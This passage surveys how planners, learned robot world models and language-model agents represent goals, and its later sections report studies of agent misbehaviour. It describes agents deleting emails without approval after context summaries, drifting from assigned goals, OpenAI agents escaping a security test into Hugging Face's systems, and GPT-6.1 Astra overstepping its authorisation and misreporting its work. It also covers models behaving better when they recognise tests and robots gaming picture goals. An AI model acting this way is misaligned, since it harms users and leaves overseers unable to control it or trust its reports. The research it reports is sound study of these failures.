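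Others think the language model can plan without outside tools. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, object that outside checkers need a lot of computing and careful design. They report that a better prompting method outperformed both earlier methods and people on standard planning benchmarks, without any tools. The models have since improved greatly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition tasks than the best planner in the same test. Laule and colleagues' own results partly support this view. Step-by-step planning was as good as PDDLCoder on lifts and slightly better on rings, and it needed about a seventieth of the input text and less than a quarter of the output.

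Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot search has therefore held up poorly, but his case for checking their plans still stands. In the competition test, VAL checked every plan against operators that people had written. Without a formal model, plans could have been checked only against a simulator, the real world or somebody's judgement. Stronger language models make fewer errors, but checking is still needed to find the plans that contain them.

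Whether to write the model down depends on how often people will use it. For a single short errand, checking the plan is easier than checking the operators. A haulage company that plans thousands of deliveries with the same three operators can have an expert check them once and then rely on the planner. The company also takes a larger risk, because if the expert overlooks a missing precondition, the planner will not check for it in any of the plans.

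## Robots that plan in a learned world model

An expert can check a haulage company's three planning operators, but writing reliable operators for a robot arm that handles cups, boxes and whatever else is on a table would be much harder. Some researchers therefore let robots learn their world models from recordings. These models don't come with hand-chosen predicates for stating goals, so researchers may instead show the robot a picture of the desired result, or have a program learn predicates and pass them to a classical planner.

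### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA 2, a neural network from Meta, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It converts each video frame into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise parts of the picture. During training, the network predicted the features of hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. Because it predicts features rather than pixels, it can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

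Ordinary video does not record the commands a robot would need to produce the same events. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no task labels. The network predicts the features of the next frame from the features of the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

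To set a goal, a person photographs the desired result. The first network divides the photograph into 256 patches and describes each with 1,408 numbers, which makes a vector (a list) of 360,448 numbers. The planner predicts the vector that each candidate movement would lead to and adds up its differences from the goal vector. With three numbers instead of 360,448, the calculation looks like this:

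```
goal picture:            (5, 2, 7)
predicted after move A:  (5, 3, 6)    distance = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2
predicted after move B:  (1, 2, 7)    distance = 4 + 0 + 0 = 4
```

The planner ranks A higher. It searches for good candidates with the cross-entropy method, which draws movements at random, keeps the best few, draws the next batch near those, and repeats. In one comparison, ten rounds of 800 movements took 16 seconds. The robot then makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again, which corrects some of the model's errors. In one reaching task, the movement with the lowest distance was only about half as long as the correct one, but the arm could cover the rest in later steps.

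Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a network trained to imitate human operators, which was also given goal pictures. Each figure in the table is an average over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Goal pictures | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
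| Grasp a cup / a box | 1 | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 1 | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 3 | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

The three pictures for the last task showed the arm gripping the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. Whoever took them had already worked out the order of the steps, so the planner only had to get from one picture to the next.

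*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate pictures used in 2025. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC, and its training data included 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions. Given only a picture of the final result, it succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The tests differ too much from those of 2025 for a direct comparison, but the low pick-and-place rate suggests that the intermediate pictures had supplied much of the plan.

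Larger models did better. In a simulated kitchen, an appliance blocked the direct route to the goal. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters tended to leave the robot arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance, while larger ones found a way around. However, Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models are close to the limit of what they can learn from the present data.

### What a picture cannot leave out

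The PDDL goal `(at package1 london)` does not specify where the truck should end up. If the goal were a photograph of the delivered package, the planner would also try to match the truck, the weather and anything else in view.

Some of these details do no harm. Suppose the goal is a picture of a cup on a shelf, taken when a notebook lay on the table. If somebody has since removed the notebook, its absence adds roughly the same distance to every plan, so it does not change which plan is best. But if the notebook has only slid a few inches, the robot can reduce the distance by pushing it back, and this may take priority over moving the cup if the notebook fills more of the picture. Any visible detail that the robot can change therefore becomes part of the goal.

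Zholus and colleagues designed a simulated task in which a robot arm had to push an object and return to its starting position, so that only the object differed between the first picture and the goal. Models succeeded only when their training used at least about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly 100 times as many as they needed for moving the arm to a given position.

A single picture also cannot express "any cup". An engineer could supply pictures of several cups and have the planner aim for the closest match, but that covers only the cups in the pictures. "Never spill" is harder, because it applies to the whole movement and the planner compares only the last predicted state with the goal. A basic PDDL goal also describes only the final state, but an author can define a predicate that records a spill, have careless movements make it true, and require it to be false at the end.

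Pictures also leave out information. A photograph of the briefcase from the PDDL manual's example, closed and at the office, would look the same whether or not the paycheck was still inside.

With a picture as the goal, a person can show how a cloth should be folded without defining a predicate for any of the folds. But it is hard to get that picture before the robot has done the work. To make goal pictures for their real-robot tests, Zholus and colleagues ran the arm through a preset motion and placed the object by hand.

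Distance to a picture also serves as both the heuristic and the goal test of a classical planner. A misleading distance can therefore let a wrong plan through, which a poor heuristic cannot. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that distances computed patch by patch give weak guidance when the arm is far from its goal, even when computed from real pictures instead of predicted ones, so better predictions alone would not solve the problem. The distance does not indicate when the robot has finished, either. In the pick-and-place trials, V-JEPA 2-AC switched to the next picture after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it had matched the current one.

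### Learning the symbols

Latplan, a system that Masataro Asai and colleagues developed, learns a PDDL model from pictures. Its training data consists of pairs of pictures taken before and after a legal move, with no labels. For a sliding-tile puzzle, each pair shows the board before and after one tile moves. One neural network learns to compress a picture into a string of ones and zeros and to reconstruct the picture from that string. Each digit serves as a fact that is either true or false. Other parts of the system group the changes between pictures into actions and learn each action's preconditions and effects. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, print part of a result. One of its operators begins roughly like this:

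```
(:action a1
  :precondition (and (not (z16)) (z36) ...)
  :effect       (and (z60) (not (z87)) ...))
```

An ordinary classical planner can use this file, but no person or program has named the facts, and `z36` need not correspond to anything a person would notice in the picture. The actions are also long, and in the model of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, each one requires about 220 facts to be false. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) explains that people or robots cannot follow such a plan directly, so Latplan converts each step back into a picture.

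Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on 280 problems. With its most successful planner, it found 270 plans. A separate program checked the pictures and found that 256 of the plans were correct. The other 14 were valid in the learned model but not in the puzzle. These figures somewhat overstate Latplan's performance because the researchers chose the best settings for each puzzle after seeing the results.

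The goal in Latplan is still a complete picture, which the network translates into facts. An engineer could in principle delete some of those facts to leave part of the goal open, but would not know which part was open. Latplan also needs retraining whenever someone adds a new object, whereas the delivery planner needs only another line in the problem file.

George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez (2018) derived symbols from a robot's skills instead of its pictures. Suppose a robot can open a cupboard and take out a bottle. It tries both skills in many situations and records when each one works and what the result is. For each skill, it then needs one symbol for the situations where the skill can start and another for those where it ends. The robot can plan to open the cupboard and then take out the bottle if the second skill can start in every situation where the first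 one ends. These symbols are easier to interpret than `z36`, because each belongs to a skill with a known purpose. But if none of the robot's skills depends on a bottle's colour, nobody can ask for the green bottle without adding a symbol.

More recent systems have a language model propose the predicates, so they come with English names. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that invents predicates as it gathers experience in *VisualPredicator*. They report that in five simulated domains it needed less experience than other approaches, coped better with unfamiliar tasks and was easier to interpret. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the system evaluates each predicate in the current situation, some of them directly from camera images. A PDDL planner then searches from the resulting facts to the goal, using operators each linked to one of the robot's skills.

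A predicate's name may not match what its test detects. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro propose candidate predicates and keeps the set that scores best. A set scores well if the planner can use it to find plans similar to successful demonstrations with little computation. The score does not measure whether the names are accurate. For example, a dishwashing robot might have a predicate called `Clean` whose test detects shine. If every shiny plate in the demonstrations was clean, the predicate will score well, and the robot will later accept a dirty plate that is shiny because it is wet. Researchers usually report how many tasks the planner solves, not how often the names are accurate, so it is hard to say how common such errors are.

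### When the planner exploits the model's errors

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result. The prediction may be good because the plan works or because the model is wrong about it, and the more plans the planner considers, the more chances it has to find one that the model wrongly predicts will work.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the best plan in simulation after every round of the planner's search. In the Wall task, the robot has to pass through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The predicted distance was almost useless for telling plans that still worked from those that no longer did. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems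 that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the robot moving half as far as it did in the pictures. The model learned both rates and underestimated the effect of each movement, and the planner exploited this error by choosing movements that were too large. The table compares several remedies.

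| Planning on Wall, without replanning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 rounds of search | 39% |
| keep every movement within the range of the training data | 52% |
| stop at the best round | 56% |
| penalise plans on which five versions of the model disagree | 61% |
| penalise movements that do not match the predicted pictures | 76% |
| retrain the model on corrected positions | 82% |

The fifth method is Tian and colleagues' own. A small extra network estimates how much movement it would take to get from each predicted state to the next, and plans with much more movement than that receive a penalty. In their tests, this added at most 3.1% to planning time. However, on one task where the planner had rarely lost good plans, success was 52% with the penalty and 67% without it.

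Replanning also helps. When the robot could make a second plan, success on Wall was 88% without the penalty and 89% with it, although these searches also stopped after ten rounds, before the plans had begun to deteriorate. But replanning cannot undo a spill. Another remedy, in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), is to collect the planner's plans, find out what they actually do, and train the model on the results, so that it learns about the unusual movements planners tend to produce.

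Planners also exploit errors in hand-written models. PDDLCoder's planner pulled a ring out from under another because no operator prohibited it. An engineer could see that the operator lacked a condition and add it, whereas the error on Wall was visible only in the data.

### When the model changes and the goal does not

A robot that keeps learning may replace its world model with a better one, and a goal stated in terms of the old model may then have no clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, after the model's ontology (the set of things it represents). His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms as separate objects, its goal refers to nothing in the model.

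He worked through a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand in cell 4, the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

de Blanc's remedy is to translate each new state into old ones and apply the old goal to the translation. A program looks for the translation under which the two models agree best. For any new cell and any movement, it should be possible to translate the cell into the old model, predict the movement there, translate the result back, and get the same answer as from the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensations. The best translation that his program found in ten runs is in the second column of this table:

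| New cell | Old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

No translation fits perfectly. If the agent moves left from new cell 3, it will be in new cell 2, but the prediction made through the old model gives about a 50% chance of cell 1.

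With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The last column applies his translation to a different goal, standing in the third cell. The agent now goes to cell 4, which is correct if the programmer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if she meant "third from the left". Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old corridor, so the old model contains no record of which one she meant.

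de Blanc described his method as ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computing for large models. He also considered defining goals by what the agent senses, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. He rejected this because programmers care about the world and not about the agent's sensors, which the agent might manipulate.

A goal stored as a picture can be reused when the model changes. The version of V-JEPA that RoboJEPA uses describes each patch with 1,664 numbers instead of 1,408, so a goal vector saved from the older model is useless with it. The new network can convert the original photograph again, although it may give more weight to different details. But a robot could also come close to its goal without doing the task, by holding a print of the photograph in front of its camera.

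With invented predicates, a change in what a goal means is easy to miss. If a team retrains the dishwashing robot and the test behind `Clean` changes, the goal file still contains the same word and the planner still accepts it. In a hand-written domain, renaming or removing a predicate makes the planner reject the old goal with an error message. The team could guard against silent changes by checking the predicate after each retraining against photographs of plates that people have labelled clean or dirty.

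### Readable, editable and binding

Anyone can see what a goal picture shows, but not which details mattered to the person who took it. Latplan's goal can be read only as a picture, because the learned facts that encode it have no names. A goal written in invented predicates reads like ordinary PDDL, but it can be trusted only as far as the names accurately describe the predicates.

Unlike MuZero's reward, all of these goals can be changed without retraining, as long as the new goal involves familiar objects. Changing a goal picture means staging a new scene, whereas with named predicates a person can change one word and leave the rest unspecified. Text instructions are even easier to edit, but they may have less effect on the robot. Zholus and colleagues tested π0.5, a robot model that takes its goal as text. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials and none of the lifting trials. The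 researchers suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data.

Whether a goal is binding depends on the planner as well as the model. A classical planner using learned predicates returns a plan only if the plan reaches the goal in its model, and can report that no plan exists. A planner that minimises distance always returns a plan. If the cup in the goal picture is locked in a cupboard, V-JEPA 2-AC will still move the arm to wherever the predicted picture looks most like the goal picture. An engineer could make the robot stop and ask for help when the distance exceeds a limit. That limit would have to apply to the distance the robot measures with its camera after moving, because Tian and colleagues' results show that a plan can have a very small predicted distance and still fail.

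## Language-model agents with goals written in plain language

The robot model π0.5 takes its goal as a sentence, and so do the most widely used agents of 2025 and 2026. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and similar coding agents each combine a language model with a scaffold, an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as editing a file or running a command. The user types a request, and the model works out the steps without hand-written operators or a plan library.

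### One sentence in a long record

A language model retains nothing between calls, so at each step the scaffold sends it the whole context again: the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, and a record of every earlier action and its result. The model replies with the next action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the record. The goal is therefore in the model's input at every step, but it may be one sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

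Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send this package from Paris to London, and ask me before you pay for anything." On a long job, the record eventually fills the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. Most scaffolds then replace the record with a model-written summary, and the agent continues from that. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this process, called compaction, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The summary might state that the agent has compared two carriers, that the cheaper one leaves on Tuesday, and that the next step is to book it. The agent could finish the job from that summary, but it would no longer have the instruction to ask before paying.

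Whether an instruction survives depends on where the user or developer put it. In OpenCode, the open-source scaffold that Salle and colleagues used, it works like this:

| Where the text is | How it reaches the model | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| system prompt, including a rules file called AGENTS.md | the scaffold sends it with every call | unchanged |
| a user's message | as part of the record | survives only if the summary repeats it |
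| a plan or notes file on disk | the agent opens the file | unchanged, but the agent has to open it again |

A BDI agent's program, by contrast, keeps each goal in a data structure until deleting it, and never summarizes the goals.

### Goals without a vocabulary

An agent that takes goals in plain language is not limited to a fixed goal vocabulary, as the delivery planner was. A user can ask for the package to arrive dry, by Tuesday, and not through the tunnel unless the ferry is full, without anyone adding a predicate. People now give agents jobs for which nobody has written a planning model. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. In another, the agent has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training.

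Some requests would be hard to formalise, such as telling a model to preserve an author's content and wording when it edits a text. OpenAI recommends this instruction to developers, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI also recommends stating the outcome the model should reach, the decisions that belong to the user, and when to stop and ask. This is close to the success and failure conditions that Winikoff and colleagues proposed for BDI goals in 2002. However, a BDI program would test those conditions, whereas here the model reads them and judges whether they hold.

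Such a goal is readable and its wording is easy to change, so the main question is whether it is binding.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

In February 2026, Meta's director of AI alignment reported that an agent had begun deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on this incident. The agent was asked to suggest emails to delete and told not to act until the user said so. After about 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised the context, and a scripted message told the agent to carry on but did not authorise any deletion.

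In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without approval before the summary, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the rule requiring approval in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the rule in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the rule was missing. When the researchers repeated the rule in the user's next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. The missing rule explains most of the violations, but not all.

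Salle and colleagues found the same kind of loss with stronger models. Their program-writing task had three rules, which prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and building on or wrapping the original. Although the models were explicitly told to include lasting constraints in their summaries, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, since each summary builds on the previous one and nothing restores a lost rule. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

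Compaction preserved the task itself much better. For the two models with the largest context windows, scores barely changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent, because the agent could reread its own files. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the user's statements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A language model did the classifying, and a second one put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the user's restrictions.

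Wang and colleagues' remedy resembles a BDI goal base. A small language model reads each user message and copies any standing rule into a separate list, which the scaffold attaches to every summary. In three test settings, this raised the share of rules that reached the model from 1–12% to 90–95%. Compliance on a question offering two actions rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. The list keeps the rules in the model's input, but the model can still break them.

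Salle and colleagues also saw agents break the rules of the program-writing task before the first summary, while the full text was still in the context, so forgetting cannot be the only cause.

### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well agents keep to a goal that stays in the system prompt throughout. Their agent managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

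The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. Four models each ran with 20 random seeds. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the drift.

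A harder version told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to cutting emissions, and to return to that goal once the fund had reached a certain size. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Agents failed more often by keeping old stocks than by buying wrong ones.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

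Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, so the context contained 30 quarters of apparently accepted practice and only one paragraph of instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt.

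Another of their experiments tested whether models would follow a changed goal. After the models had spent 15 quarters maximising profits, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximising profits, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first. This problem doesn't arise when a dispatcher changes `london` to `lyon` in a PDDL file, because the planner works only from the current file.

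Plain-text instructions can also contain two competing goals. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and the next user message set low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user message. A planner takes its goal from a single place, so there is no question of which text to follow.

### Violations that depend on the reason

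Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, applied the test to coding agents. They put a rule in AGENTS.md, which kept it in the system prompt, and gave the agent 12 coding requests in a row. The code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice about a regulator. They also tested the opposite of each rule to compare drift in both directions.

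One rule told the agent to make a payment service fast by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. When comments urged better security, GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. With the opposite rule and comments urging speed, it drifted little. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a rule to keep customers' data identifiable when comments raised privacy concerns, but hardly ever abandoned a rule to make the data anonymous. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy under pressure and told the user it was doing so to preserve data.

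Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the codebases were small and the rules somewhat contrived. A careful employee might also hesitate to follow a rule after reading that auditors had objected to it. But an employee could ask the legal department, while the agent acted on a comment that anyone with access to the code could have written.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

After OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none.

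On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. The news reports give no failure rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much worse the model was than the previous version.

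OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had improved on its predecessor at staying within scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This restriction does not depend on how a model interprets its instructions.

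### A training fault, or one piece of evidence among others

One interpretation is that these failures come from flaws in training and will disappear as models improve. Drift in the trading test almost vanished within a year, Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules that GPT-5.3-Codex dropped, and the failure rate on OpenAI's scope test fell from 48% to zero in one model generation. On this view, GPT-6.1 Astra was an ordinary regression, the kind software companies find and fix before release.

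The other interpretation is that a learned system treats a stated goal as evidence about what to do, and weighs it against the rest of the context and the values it acquired in training. This explains why emphatic wording helps, why a long record of contrary behaviour can outweigh the prompt, and why the same model breaks a rule but follows the reverse of that rule. It also fits Arike and colleagues' finding that, with the plain prompt and the profit goal, the more capable models drifted more, scoring above 0.9 where the weaker ones scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

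The second interpretation is hard to dispute as a description of the mechanism, because no component of a language model compares each action with the goal, as a planner does. The disagreement is over whether training can make the goal always outweigh everything else in the context. Not everyone would want that. In a hospital simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to see insured patients first and counted it as drift when the agents put the sickest first, even though most people would prefer that behavior.

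Several observations could separate the two views:

- **Direction.** An agent that merely forgets a rule should forget its mirror image about as often. Saebo and colleagues' results are lopsided, which favours weighing, at least in the small models they tested. Some violations that occurred without any hostile comments do look like forgetting, because a second check found no sign of intent.
- **Strength of the reason.** Researchers could make the comments in the code more serious step by step and repeat the test with each new model. If training removes the fault, violations should stay near zero at every level. If models weigh the goal, a better model may only need a stronger reason.
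- **New settings.** A model that has learned to follow goals should also do so in situations that its developers devised after training it. Menon and colleagues' transcripts from a weaker agent were such a situation for several models that had passed the original test. OpenAI added a similar caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within a week of publishing it, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

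Tests of the newest models are becoming harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Records of ordinary use that show how often agents exceed what their users authorised would be better evidence than another score of zero on a test.
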